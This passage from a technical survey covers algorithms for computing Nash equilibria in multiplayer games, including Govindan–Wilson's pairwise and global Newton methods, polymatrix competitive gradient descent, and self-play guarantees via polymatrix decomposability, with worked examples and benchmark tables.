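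Even full Newton steps can cycle. Suppose that entering pays 7 if the two rivals make the same choice and −1 if only one of them enters, while staying out still pays 0. If all firms start by entering with probability 1/4, the local payoff from entering is 6 − 4(y + z), and in the fully mixed solution each firm enters with probability 3/4. Starting from 3/4, the local payoff is 4(y + z) − 2, and the fully mixed solution is 1/4. A solver that always returned the fully mixed solution would alternate between these two points, although neither is an equilibrium of the original game. At 3/4 it could instead return the local equilibrium in which everyone enters, and the procedure would stop there, at a true equilibrium.

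### The global Newton method

*A global Newton method to compute Nash equilibria* (Govindan and Wilson, 2003), published a year earlier, describes a slower method with a stronger guarantee. The method gives every action a fixed bonus, multiplied by a number λ. When λ is large enough, the bonuses outweigh the original payoffs, and the only equilibrium is for each player to choose the action with the largest bonus. The method then follows the equilibrium as λ falls. Whenever λ passes through zero, the bonuses vanish and the current profile is an equilibrium of the original game.

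In the entry game, suppose the three firms receive bonuses of 1, 2 and 3 for entering and no bonus for staying out. These bonuses produce the following path.

- While λ is above 1, all firms enter. At λ = 1 the first firm leaves, and the path reaches λ = 0 at (0, 1, 1).
- At λ = −1/3, the third firm becomes indifferent and reduces its probability of entering to 1/3. The first firm is now indifferent too.
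- Both of these firms mix and λ rises again, passing zero at (1/2, 1, 1/2).
- At λ = 1/3 the first firm enters for certain and the third leaves. λ then falls and passes zero at (1, 1, 0).
- Below zero, the remaining firms leave one after the other, and the path never returns to zero.

This run finds three of the seven equilibria. A complete path finds an odd number of equilibria, except for special choices of the bonuses.

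With two players, the path consists of straight segments, and for suitable bonuses its corners are exactly those of the Lemke–Howson algorithm. With more players the path can curve, so a program has to follow it in small steps and correct the accumulated errors. Sometimes the program loses the path and starts to cycle. Berg and Sandholm (2017) recount in *Exclusion Method for Finding Nash Equilibrium in Multiplayer Games* that Govindan and Wilson needed many small steps for reasonable accuracy and saw that the path could twist and reverse many times. Govindan and Wilson had also observed that the pairwise method usually converges from any start but can get stuck.

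Blum and colleagues combine the two methods. They first run the pairwise approximation, then choose bonuses that make its result an exact equilibrium, and finally follow the equilibrium as the bonuses shrink to zero. For example, if the firms in the entry game have reached p = 0.75, entering pays −1/8, so a bonus of 1/8 makes them indifferent. As the bonus b shrinks to zero, the equilibrium √((1 + b)/2) moves from 0.75 to 1/√2. In their experiments, this path-following always converged when it started from a good approximation, although no theorem guarantees it.

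### Results on graphical games

Blum and colleagues tested the methods on graphical games with three actions per player and with players arranged in a ring, a road two players wide or a square grid. They solved games with up to 45 players to within 10^−12, whereas an earlier approximate algorithm left average errors of 0.01 to 0.03 on games with random payoffs. Computing the local payoffs was feasible because each player's payoff depended on only a few neighbours.

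When the pairwise stage succeeded, path-following finished within a second, so the pairwise stage took almost all the running time. 29% of the games needed at least one restart from new random values. On ten road games and eight ring games, the pairwise stage had not converged after ten restarts. The global Newton method on its own found an equilibrium within ten restarts in every game.

Each round can also be hard to solve. Finding even an approximate equilibrium of a pairwise game is PPAD-hard when the allowed regret is a constant below about 0.088, and Lemke's algorithm can take exponentially many pivots.

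Replacing the original game with one large pairwise game works worse in practice. Wright, Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2011), in *Linear Solvers for Nonlinear Games*, tested this on 160 random games with 3 to 18 players and two actions each. Their conversion adds a player for every combination of actions of all players but one, or at least 5,120 additional players for a ten-player game. Howson's algorithm solved only 40 of the converted games, even with a very imprecise conversion. The global Newton method solved all but three of the original games and was orders of magnitude faster.

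### GameTracer and Gambit

Blum and Shelton implemented both of Govindan and Wilson's methods in a program called GameTracer. Gambit includes this code as gambit-gnm for the global Newton method and gambit-ipa for the pairwise method.

Berg and Sandholm tested both on nine classes of games with three players and three actions each. *Fast Complete Algorithm for Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2020) reprints the results, and the table shows five of the nine classes. A game counted as unsolved if the program got stuck, returned nothing or left a regret above 0.001.

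| Games | gambit-ipa: time | gambit-ipa: unsolved | gambit-gnm: time | gambit-gnm: unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 0.04 s | 0% | 0.24 s | 0.1% |
| Price competition (Bertrand) | 0.05 s | 75% | 0.05 s | 30% |
| Pairwise | 0.04 s | 79% | 0.06 s | 1% |
| Negatively correlated payoffs | 0.05 s | 94% | 0.13 s | 3% |
| Random graphical | 0.04 s | 96% | 0.08 s | 3% |

The failures on pairwise games are surprising because a pairwise game is its own first-order approximation, so one full Newton round should solve it. Blum and colleagues' program also immediately solved road games made of pairwise rock-paper-scissors. The fault may therefore lie in the implementation. The tests used version 15 of Gambit. According to the changelog on the Gambit Project's *Install* page, version 16.2.0, from April 2024, corrected gambit-ipa, which could return profiles that were not equilibria. The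 failure rates in the table may not apply to the current program.

Both programs have failed to solve larger games in the time they were given. *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023) reports that neither found an equilibrium within an hour for a three-player Blotto game, in which players divide their forces among several fields. Checking all pure profiles took 72 seconds. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) reports stopping both programs after ten minutes on a reduced version of three-player Kuhn poker.

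Ganzfried's own method keeps the products, introduces a new unknown for each one, and passes the resulting quadratic equations to Gurobi, a commercial optimiser. The method solved every game in the nine classes, in 0.03 seconds or less on average. But it exceeded a 15-minute limit in 58% of the games with five players, three actions each and random payoffs.

### Equilibria that the search misses

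From each starting point, gambit-ipa finds at most one equilibrium. On the three-player game with nine equilibria, where Turocy had found seven with the global Newton method, gambit-ipa returned only the one in which everyone chooses their first action. A different starting point can lead to a different equilibrium. On a version of this game with one payoff changed, QuantEcon shows one run of the pairwise method ending at a pure equilibrium and another at a fully mixed one. The global Newton method found two equilibria in one run and all nine in another.

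On large ring games, Blum and colleagues found new equilibria with almost every restart, which suggests that many remained undiscovered. They also proved that deciding whether a graphical game has more than one equilibrium is NP-hard, even when each player has only two actions and at most four neighbours.

### Cheaper local games

A compact description of the original game can reduce the computation needed to build the local ones. An Aalto University bachelor's thesis, *Computing approximate Nash equilibria in action graph games with iterated polymatrix approximation*, did this for action-graph games, which represent how players' actions affect one another. Its implementation was much faster than the original but no more accurate.

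Another method, ADIDAS from *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021), repeatedly builds a pairwise approximation from sampled payoffs and adjusts the strategies in response. It can handle games with billions of outcomes, but it isn't guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium. It found an approximate equilibrium in every random graphical game tested in *Spatial Branch-and-Bound for Computing Multiplayer Nash Equilibrium* (2025).

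## Polymatrix competitive gradient descent

In machine learning, several neural networks often train at once, each with its own loss. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, has a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. Training is then a game in which each player chooses a network's parameters to minimize a loss rather than maximize a payoff. *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent* (Ma, Letcher and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method (PCGD) for such games with any number of players. Like Govindan and Wilson's method, PCGD solves a sequence of local pairwise games. Because network parameters, unlike probabilities, can be any real numbers, each round reduces to one system of linear equations.

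### Competitive gradient descent for two players

In gradient descent, a player with loss f moves their parameters by −η∇f, where η is the step size. This is the step a that minimises a · ∇f + |a|²/(2η), a linear model of the loss plus a penalty on long steps, for which the model is unreliable. If all players do this at once, each ignores that the others are moving too.

Suppose the first player's loss is xy and the second's is −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient descent with step size η moves the players from (x, y) to (x − ηy, y + ηx), which is √(1 + η²) times as far from the origin. The players therefore spiral outwards for any step size.

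Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, add the interaction between the two steps to the local model. If the players' steps are a and b, the first player minimises ay + ab + a²/(2η) and the second minimises −bx − ab + b²/(2η). Setting the derivatives to zero gives

a = −η(y + b),  b = η(x + a),

so each player responds to the position the other is moving to. The solution brings the players closer to the origin by a factor of √(1 + η²), the same factor by which gradient descent drives them away.

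A stronger interaction speeds up convergence. With losses αxy and −αxy, each step multiplies the distance to the equilibrium by 1/√(1 + η²α²). At η = 0.2, this factor is 0.98 for α = 1, 0.86 for α = 3 and 0.64 for α = 6. In Schäfer and Anandkumar's tests with these values, three established alternatives to gradient descent failed at α = 3, and every method except theirs diverged at α = 6.

They also trained a small GAN on data with two clusters, using four step sizes between 0.005 and 0.4. Their method reproduced both clusters at every step size, while the others cycled between the clusters and then became unstable. Each step of their method requires more computation, but when estimating a covariance matrix it needed less than half as many model evaluations as the other methods, because it stayed stable with larger steps.

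The local model leaves out the second derivatives of a player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters. Schäfer and Anandkumar give several reasons for this. With these second derivatives included, the point where the derivative is zero is the player's worst step if the loss curves downwards more strongly than the penalty curves upwards. They may also be a poor guide to the loss further away, because a small, rapid ripple in the loss can dominate them.

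### Which terms the pairwise form drops

With three players, the natural extension is a trilinear model. Let the players' steps be a, b and c. The first player's loss is then approximately

L + a · g_1 + b · g_2 + c · g_3 + aᵀBb + aᵀCc + bᵀDc + T(a, b, c),

where L is the current loss and g_1, g_2 and g_3 are its gradients with respect to the three players' parameters. The matrices B, C and D contain mixed second derivatives, and T is a three-way term built from mixed third derivatives. The other two players have similar expansions, and everyone adds the penalty on their own step.

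Ma and colleagues drop two of these terms, bᵀDc and T(a, b, c). Dropping bᵀDc does not change the solution. This term describes how the interaction between the other two players affects the first player's loss, but it does not contain a, so the first player's best reply stays the same. The terms b · g_2 and c · g_3 are irrelevant for the same reason, although they keep them.

The three-way term does contain a. With it, the first player's best reply is

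a = −η(g_1 + Bb + Cc + T(·, b, c)),

where T(·, b, c) is the derivative of T with respect to a. Its entries are sums of products of entries of b and c. Without it, the best reply is linear in the other players' steps.

The entry game shows how large the difference is. The first firm's loss is −x + 2xyz, and we can treat the probabilities as ordinary parameters as long as they stay between 0 and 1. If all three firms start at 1/2 and take the same step s, then s satisfies s = η(1/2 − 2s − 2s²) in the full model, while the pairwise model omits the 2s² term. The table gives the firms' probability of entering after one step.

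| Step size η | Gradient descent | Pairwise model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5500 | 0.5417 | 0.5414 |
| 1 | 1.0000 | 0.6667 | 0.6514 |
| No penalty | – | 0.7500 | 0.7071 |

At η = 0.1, the pairwise terms account for nearly all of the correction to gradient descent. Without a penalty, the pairwise model gives a probability of 0.75, as in the pairwise entry game, while the full model gives the exact equilibrium probability, 1/√2.

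### Computing the step

To write the conditions for n players together, let ξ be the list of each player's gradient with respect to their own parameters. The game Hessian H is the matrix that collects how each player's own gradient changes with every player's parameters. Its block in row i and column j contains the mixed second derivatives of player i's loss with respect to the parameters of i and j. Let H_o be the same matrix with the diagonal blocks, which describe each player's own curvature, set to zero. The best-reply conditions of all players are then

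ξ + H_o · step + step/η = 0,

and solving for the step gives the PCGD update:

step = −η (I + ηH_o)⁻¹ ξ.

Because probabilities cannot be negative, Howson's method must determine whether each strategy has zero probability or is a best response. No such choice arises here, since parameters can be negative. The penalty also makes each player's local loss convex, with exactly one minimum, where the derivative is zero. The PPAD-hardness of pairwise games therefore does not apply to these local games.

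A unique solution requires I + ηH_o to be invertible, which it always is when every pairwise interaction is zero-sum. It may not be invertible when players cooperate. For example, if both players have the loss xy and η = 1, the conditions are a + b = −y and a + b = −x, which contradict each other unless x = y. Ma and colleagues avoid such cases by assuming that η is small enough.

Writing down H_o is impractical for neural networks. In the Snake experiment described below, each of four players has about 105,000 parameters if the network's layers are fully connected, so H has about 175 billion entries. But a program can multiply H_o by a vector v without storing the matrix. It computes a gradient, takes the dot product with v, and differentiates the result. With automatic differentiation, this Hessian-vector product takes only a small constant factor more time than evaluating the loss.

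Krylov methods solve a linear system My = r using only products of this kind. They approximate the solution by a combination of r, Mr, M²r and so on, and improve it with each further product. Ma and colleagues use the conjugate gradient method, which requires a symmetric positive definite matrix, so they solve MᵀMy = Mᵀr instead. They start from the previous round's solution and stop when the remaining error is small enough. For two-player games that are not zero-sum, Schäfer and Anandkumar recommend GMRES or BiCGSTAB, two Krylov methods that do not need a symmetric matrix.

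The inverse can also be expanded as a series:

(I + ηH_o)⁻¹ = I − ηH_o + η²H_o² − …,

provided that ηH_o is small enough. The first term alone gives gradient descent, which is the best reply if the others stand still. The first two terms give the best reply if the others take a gradient step, and so on. For very small η only the first term matters. *Competitive Gradient Optimization* (2022) accordingly finds that the two-player method becomes plain gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. Any advantage must come from steps that are long relative to the interactions.

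Schäfer and Anandkumar believed that this series recovers higher-order versions of LOLA, a learning method in which players consider how changes in their own parameters will influence their opponents' next steps. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) proved in *COLA* that it does not. In competitive gradient descent, players respond to the others' steps but treat them as given, as in any Nash equilibrium. The difference affects what the players learn. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, competitive gradient descent led to mutual defection, whereas LOLA can find tit-for-tat, a strategy that sustains cooperation.

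### Four players with zero-sum interactions

Ma and colleagues illustrate their method with four players, each of whom controls a single number. Every pair plays a zero-sum game in which the player with the lower index has the loss θ_iθ_j and the other has −θ_iθ_j. Player 1's total loss, for example, is θ_1θ_2 + θ_1θ_3 + θ_1θ_4. The game Hessian is

| | θ_1 | θ_2 | θ_3 | θ_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
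| Player 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Player 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

and the only equilibrium is the origin. There are no three-way terms and no curvature in a player's own parameter, so the local model describes the game exactly.

Suppose η = 1 and everyone starts at 1. The gradients are 3, 1, −1 and −3, so simultaneous gradient descent moves the players to (−2, 0, 2, 4). PCGD moves them to (0, 0, 0, 1). Player 4 would move up by 3 if the others stood still, but each of them moves down by 1, which leaves player 4 with no reason to move.

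The general behaviour follows from the eigenvalues of H, which are about ±2.41i and ±0.41i. Every starting point is a sum of two components, one for each pair of eigenvalues. Gradient descent multiplies their lengths by √(1 + 2.41²) ≈ 2.61 and √(1 + 0.41²) ≈ 1.08 at each step, so both grow. PCGD divides them by the same numbers, so the components shrink by factors of 0.38 and 0.92. A larger step size η makes them shrink faster, and PCGD converges in this game for every η.

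### What the convergence theorem covers

Like any matrix, the game Hessian H is the sum of a symmetric part, S = (H + Hᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (H − Hᵀ)/2. Between two players, A captures the competitive part of their interaction and S captures the cooperative part. S also contains each player's own curvature. In the four-player example, S is zero.

Ma and colleagues' theorem concerns local Nash equilibria, where no player gains from a small change in their own parameters. If H is invertible at such an equilibrium and η is below 1/(4‖S‖), where ‖S‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of S, PCGD converges to it exponentially from any starting point close enough. This bound on η does not depend on A, so the players can use the same step size however strongly they compete. Other methods, such as extragradient, require smaller steps when competition is strong.

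The paper's example and parts of its proof use the larger limit 1/(2‖S‖). The smaller limit comes from a loose estimate in the proof, which bounds a quantity below by −2‖S‖ when it could use −‖S‖. With the tighter bound, the argument also works for the larger limit.

The step size η must still be small enough for the curvature of each player's own loss. If one player chooses x to minimise α(x² − y²) and the other chooses y to maximise it, the players do not interact, so PCGD is the same as gradient descent and multiplies both parameters by 1 − 2αη at each step. With η = 0.2, PCGD converges for α = 3 and diverges for α = 6.

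The theorem is worded too broadly, because its proof assumes that S has no negative eigenvalues, which is not true at every local Nash equilibrium. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) had already distinguished local Nash equilibria from stable fixed points, where all gradients are zero, H is invertible and S has no negative eigenvalues. The theorem holds for local Nash equilibria that are also stable fixed points.

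PCGD can move away from a Nash equilibrium when S has a negative eigenvalue, as in a game from Vater, Foglia and colleagues (2025), *A low-rank symplectic gradient adjustment method for computing Nash equilibria*. The losses are x² + 3xy and y² + 3xy. The origin is a Nash equilibrium because each player would increase their own loss by moving alone, but S has eigenvalues 5 and −1. If the players start at (0.1, −0.1) and use η = 0.04, which is below the theorem's limit of 0.05, each PCGD step takes them about 4.5% further from the origin. Both players can lower their losses by moving in opposite directions together.

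Even an exactly pairwise game with a single equilibrium can cause this problem. In a three-player version of matching pennies, the first player wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. If x, y and z measure the players' distances from the equilibrium, we can write the losses as −xy, −yz and xz. The limit is then 1/4, but with η = 0.2 PCGD moves away from the equilibrium, eventually by about 9% per step, while with η = 2 it would converge. Martin and Sandholm (2023) tested methods on this game in *ApproxED*, which studies how to minimise players' regrets directly. Their own two methods converged, and the earlier methods they ran diverged.

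PCGD can also converge to a point that is not a local Nash equilibrium, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. In an example from Letcher and colleagues, the two players' losses are x³ + xy and −xy. PCGD converges to the origin from nearby starting points, but the first player could lower their loss there by moving to a slightly negative x.

Dropping the three-way terms does not affect any of these results. Close to an equilibrium all steps are short, and the three-way terms contribute products of two steps, which are smaller still. The full multilinear method would have the same fixed points as PCGD and the same rate of convergence near them. Further away, the two methods may take different paths and end up at different equilibria.

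### How hard the full multilinear step is

Ma and colleagues justify the pairwise form on the grounds that solving multilinear equations is NP-hard, as Hillar and Lim proved. But that theorem concerns the hardest systems of this kind. The equations for a single training step also contain a penalty, and they are easy to solve if the step size is small enough.

To see why, let s be a guess at everybody's steps, and let G(s) be the list of best replies to that guess:

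G(s) = −η(ξ + H_o s + Q(s)),

where Q(s) collects the three-way terms. A solution is a point with G(s) = s. Suppose that we only consider guesses of length at most r = 2η|ξ|, twice the length of the gradient step. For two such guesses, the distance between the replies is at most

q = η(‖H_o‖ + Kr)

times the distance between the guesses, where K depends on the size of the third derivatives. For small enough η, q is at most 1/2. The replies then also have length at most η|ξ| + r/2 = r, so G never leads out of this region.

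By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the region contains exactly one solution, and applying G repeatedly converges to it. The error at least halves in each round, so 20 rounds reduce it by a factor of at least a million. The solution is an equilibrium of the full local game because, apart from the penalty, each player's local loss is still linear in their own step. In the entry game with η = 0.1, starting from a step of zero, the first four rounds give 0.05, 0.0395, 0.0418 and 0.0413, and the solution is 0.0414. The only other solution with equal steps is about −6.04, far outside the range where the local model is meaningful.

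This argument requires the step size to be small relative to all the interactions, including the pairwise ones, whereas PCGD is most useful when it is not. In the four-player example with η = 1, applying G repeatedly would diverge. We can avoid this by solving the pairwise part exactly in each round:

s ← −η(I + ηH_o)⁻¹(ξ + Q(s)).

If the iteration starts from zero, the first round gives the PCGD step, and later rounds correct it for the three-way terms. If all pairwise interactions are zero-sum, multiplying by this inverse never makes a vector longer, so the rounds converge whenever η²K|ξ| is at most 1/4, however strong the pairwise interactions are.

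The difficulty returns when the three-way terms have a large effect within a single step. Suppose that three players each control one number, starting at zero, and player i's loss is θ_i + θ_1θ_2θ_3. There are no pairwise interactions at the origin, so in PCGD everyone moves by −η. In the full model, the steps must satisfy

a = −η(1 + bc),  b = −η(1 + ac),  c = −η(1 + ab).

With η = 1/4, a nearby solution has every player move by about −0.27. This solution gets farther away as η grows and no longer exists above η = 1/2. With η = 1, the only solutions are (1, 1, −2) and its rearrangements, so players in identical positions would have to take different steps, and the equations do not determine which player takes which step.

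With thousands of parameters, such systems could be as hard to solve as Hillar and Lim's. If η is very large, the penalty almost disappears and leaves the equations ξ + H_o s + Q(s) = 0, which can be almost any multilinear system. So NP-hardness is a concern only when steps are long enough for the three-way terms to matter, and PCGD is also a poor approximation for those steps. When the three-way terms are small, the full step is easy to compute but differs little from the pairwise one.

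The number of terms is a more practical obstacle. In the full model, a player's condition has one term for every subset of the other players, so it has 8 terms with four players and 512 with ten. The pairwise model has one term for the player's own gradient and one for each opponent, or 10 with ten players.

### Snake, soccer and electricity

Ma and colleagues tested PCGD on three games in which players learn by trial and error. Each player's policy is a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives a probability for each possible move. The gradients and mixed second derivatives are averages over all possible courses of the game, which a program estimates from a sample of games. The formula for the second derivatives comes from *Competitive Policy Optimization* (Prajapat, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2020), which derives it for the two-player method.

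The baselines were simultaneous gradient descent, extragradient and symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA). In extragradient, the players take a trial step, compute their gradients there, and apply them from the original position. SGA adds a correction to the gradient, computed from the antisymmetric part A of the game Hessian.

In Snake, four snakes move on a 20-by-20 board. Eating a fruit earns 1 point, crashing loses 1, and being the last survivor earns 1. A snake earns 20 points if another snake crashes into it, so trapping opponents is worth far more than anything else. Training took 15,000 rounds of 32 games each.

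In the soccer game, four players each defend a goal on an 8-by-8 field. They can pick up the ball, steal it from one another and carry it into any opponent's goal. The scorer earns 1 point. The penalties are unclear, because the paper's main text gives −1 to everyone else, while the appendix gives −1 to the player who conceded the goal and −0.25 to the other two. Training took 20,000 rounds of 16 games each.

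For both games, Ma and colleagues used each algorithm to train four policies together. They then mixed policies from the PCGD group with policies from one of the other groups, in ratios of 1:3, 2:2 and 3:1. The PCGD policies won more than twice as often as the others, even when one PCGD policy faced three opponents that had trained together.

The source of this advantage is unclear. The description suggests that each algorithm was trained only once, so part of the difference could be luck. All four also used the same learning rate within each game, 0.001 in Snake and 0.01 in soccer, although the best rate may differ between them. A high win rate against particular opponents also does not show that the policies are close to an equilibrium, since another strategy might still beat them easily. Measuring the players' regrets would have tested this.

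The third experiment simulates an electricity market with six locations. Three learning generators choose how much capacity to offer, and a market operator chooses the cheapest way to meet demand, which also determines the price at each location. A generator can therefore raise prices by withholding supply. Six other generators have fixed offers, so that there is always enough electricity. If the price at a location exceeds a threshold, demand there falls by half in the next period. Each simulation lasts five periods on average.

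All four algorithms led to similar profits. PCGD reached them much faster than gradient descent and extragradient, and slightly faster than SGA, in both training steps and elapsed time. Solving the linear systems added little to the total time, because simulating the market took most of it.

None of the experiments includes the full multilinear step, so they do not show how much the missing three-way terms matter. Ma and colleagues warn that the pairwise approximation may be inadequate for games with strong interactions among three or more players. They also leave open how PCGD behaves in games where players could benefit from cooperating.

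### Later tests and related methods

Beard's undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, reports a less favourable comparison. PCGD performed about as well as simultaneous gradient descent in OpenAI's multi-agent particle environments, which are simple simulated worlds where several agents move around and interact.

Researchers also disagree about how much computation the linear systems require. Martin and Sandholm call it prohibitive when there are many parameters, and their GAN results do not include PCGD. Ma and colleagues found that PCGD updates were often not much slower than gradient descent, but simulating the games took up much of the time in their experiments. GANs have no slow simulation, so the extra computation would make up a larger share of the training time.

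Some three-player GANs have no three-way terms, so a pairwise approximation leaves out none of the interactions between players. In one design, the generator interacts with a discriminator and with a classifier, which assigns images to categories, but the discriminator and classifier do not interact with each other. *Three-Player Game Training Dynamics* (2022) models this design as two two-player games that share the generator.

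More recent work tries to avoid computing mixed second derivatives. Vater and colleagues estimate them from how the gradients change between one step and the next, and use the estimates in a two-player version of SGA. *MultiLRSGA* (Foglia, Colao and Borzì, 2026) extends this to any number of players and proves convergence near a stable equilibrium if the initial estimates are accurate enough. Its condition on the step size becomes stricter as the number of players and the strength of the interactions grow, whereas the limit for PCGD does not depend on the strength of competition. The estimates also take up as much memory as the full game Hessian, which rules out large networks in the method's current form.

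Schäfer and Anandkumar listed the full multilinear method as an open problem in 2019. None of the later methods described here implements it, and *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still names the higher-order payoff tensor as the obstacle to extending its two-player results. Foglia and colleagues use only pairwise interactions, and their three-player test game has no three-way terms.

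## How close Leduc poker is to a pairwise game

The experiments with PCGD did not measure the effect of omitting the three-way terms. In a finite game, the payoffs directly give a bound on this effect. The bound is large for most games. But in three-player Leduc poker, a small card game that researchers often use as a test case, a pairwise game reproduces the payoffs almost exactly as long as all players use the kinds of strategies that programs learn.

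### From errors in payoffs to regret

Suppose that a pairwise game has the same players and actions as the original game, and that no payoff differs between the two by more than δ. Expected payoffs are weighted averages of these payoffs, so they also differ by at most δ. Let u_i be player i's payoff in the original game and v_i the payoff in the pairwise game, and let x be a profile in which no player's regret in the pairwise game exceeds ε. For every action s of player i,

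u_i(s, x) ≤ v_i(s, x) + δ ≤ v_i(x) + ε + δ ≤ u_i(x) + ε + 2δ.

An ε-equilibrium of the pairwise game is therefore an (ε + 2δ)-equilibrium of the original. The same argument works in the other direction, so every equilibrium of the original game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the pairwise one.

A linear program can find the smallest possible δ. Its unknowns are δ and the pairwise payoffs, and it has two inequalities for every payoff in the original table. A lower bound is easier to get. When one player's action is fixed and two opponents each choose between two actions, that player's four payoffs form a two-by-two table. In a pairwise game, the table's two diagonals have equal sums. In general, δ is at least a quarter of the gap between those sums. In the entry game the gap is 2, so δ is at least 0.5, and the pairwise version attains this minimum.

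The bound on regret is then 1, but the largest regret at any equilibrium of the pairwise entry game is only 0.094. The bound is loose partly because regret depends only on comparisons between a player's own actions. If we pay each firm an extra 1 whenever both its rivals enter, whatever the firm itself does, every regret stays the same. But the gap of 2 for entering becomes a gap of 1 for entering and 1 for staying out, which lowers δ to 0.25 and the bound to 0.5.

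The rest comes from averaging over the rivals' actions. When the rivals enter with probabilities y and z, the pairwise game overstates the expected payoff from entering by (1 − 2y)(1 − 2z)/2. This is 0.5 or −0.5 when both rivals' actions are certain, but only 0.125 when both enter with probability 0.75. The error arises only when the firm itself enters, which it does three quarters of the time, so the average error in its payoff is 0.75 · 0.125 ≈ 0.094.

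### A game with only a three-way term

In the parity game, three players each choose +1 or −1, and everyone receives the product s_1 s_2 s_3. We find the best pairwise fit under uniform play by minimising the average squared error over all eight action combinations. This amounts to an analysis of variance, which splits a payoff into a constant, effects of single actions and interactions. *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the two-player payoffs within a pairwise game.

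For the entry game, let +1 mean entering and −1 staying out. The first firm's payoff is then

(1 + s_1)(1 − s_2 − s_3 − s_2 s_3)/4.

The firm's choice depends only on the four terms that contain s_1, which are s_1, s_1 s_2, s_1 s_3 and s_1 s_2 s_3. Their coefficients have the same size, so the three-way term accounts for a quarter of the relevant variation. Removing the terms that contain s_2 s_3 leaves the earlier pairwise entry game.

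In the parity game, the three-way term accounts for all the variation, so the best pairwise fit always gives every player 0, and every profile is an equilibrium of that fit. In the original game, half of the eight combinations have the product −1. Each player then receives −1 and could get +1 by switching, a regret of 2, which is the largest possible with these payoffs. The gap in this game is 4, so δ = 1 and the regret equals the bound of 2δ.

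A game can be far from pairwise as a whole and still be close to pairwise around the profiles the players use. For example, near the profile in which everyone chooses +1, we can replace s_2 s_3 by s_2 + s_3 − 1. This is correct unless both opponents choose −1, when it gives −3 instead of 1.

### Self-play with more than two players

*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) uses this idea to explain why self-play can succeed in games with more than two players, which theory had not predicted. In self-play, a program learns by playing against copies of itself and later meets opponents it has never trained with. This is safe in two-player zero-sum games because no-regret learning leads to an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees the value of the game against any opponent. No such guarantee exists for games with more players,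 yet programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at six-player Texas hold 'em.

One difficulty is that the copies' choices can become correlated during training. No-regret learners approach a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution over actions in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. Suppose two players each choose a or b. They receive 1 and 0 if both choose a, 0 and 1 if both choose b, and −1 each if they differ. If they play (a, a) half the time and (b, b) the other half, each expects 1/2, and neither would gain by committing to one action. But if each chooses independently in a new match, with equal probability of a and b, each expects −1/4. The first player would expect 0 by always choosing a, so the independent strategies are not an equilibrium.

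Even when the strategies form an equilibrium, they may fail against players who learned separately. In the three-player coordination game, a player who has learned to choose A expects a payoff of 4 but gets 0 when the other two players have learned B. Requiring payoffs to sum to zero doesn't solve the problem. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) tested several forms of self-play on two simple symmetric zero-sum games, and none reliably avoided a loss in the worst case.

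### Vulnerability and subgame stability

MacQueen and Wright define a player's vulnerability as the player's payoff when everyone plays the learned strategies minus the lowest payoff the player could get if the opponents changed theirs. The opponents may choose any strategies but cannot correlate them.

They call a game δ-constant-sum polymatrix if some pairwise game with a constant total payoff matches every player's payoff to within δ. This deals with the loss of correlation in three steps:

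- A coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game is one of the pairwise game too, up to a gain of 2δ from deviating. The proof is the same as for the basic bound.
- In a constant-sum pairwise game with n players, separating the strategies multiplies the possible gain by at most n, for the same reason that average strategies approach an equilibrium in zero-sum networks.
- Returning to the original game adds another 2δ.

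The separate strategies are therefore a 2(n + 1)δ-equilibrium of the original game, or an 8δ-equilibrium with three players.

This does not show that vulnerability is low, since vulnerability can be large even when δ is zero. In a game called Offense-Defense, player 0 relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other. An attacker takes 1 from player 0 if player 0 relaxes. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 attacks player 0, player 1 takes 1 from player 2, and vice versa. All other payoffs are zero. The game has an equilibrium in which player 0 relaxes and the other two attack each other. If only one of them switched to attacking player 0, that player would gain 1 from player 0 but lose 1 to the other attacker. But if both switch, player 0 loses 2.

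The weakness is visible in the separate two-player games. In the game between players 0 and 1 alone, player 1 would gain 1 by attacking, and only the threat from player 2 prevents it. MacQueen and Wright therefore call a profile γ-subgame stable if no player could gain more than γ by deviating in any one of the two-player games. Their main theorem requires a constant-sum pairwise game within δ of the original in which every 2nδ-equilibrium is γ-subgame stable. Strategies learned by self-play then have a vulnerability of at most

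(n − 1)γ + 2δ.

In a pairwise game, each opponent's effect on the player's payoff is separate, so the worst case is the sum of the worst cases against each opponent. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player also loses exactly what the opponent gains, which is at most γ. Replacing one game's payoffs with the other's adds at most 2δ. In Offense-Defense, γ = 1 and δ = 0, so the bound is 2, which is player 0's actual vulnerability.

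### The Leduc experiments

Three-player Leduc poker uses eight cards, in four ranks and two suits. Each player pays an ante of 1 and receives a private card. After a betting round with bets of 2, the dealer reveals a public card, and a second round follows with bets of 4. The players together have 25,800 information sets, the situations they can tell apart when they have to act. The whole game is too large for the linear program that would find its δ.

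MacQueen and Wright instead looked for a pairwise game that fits only the strategies learned by self-play. They used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which reduces regret separately at each information set. They trained 900 profiles from random starting points, for 1,000 iterations each, and divided them into 30 batches of 30. Each batch gives 30³ = 27,000 match-ups, because each of the three players can use their strategy from any of the 30 profiles.

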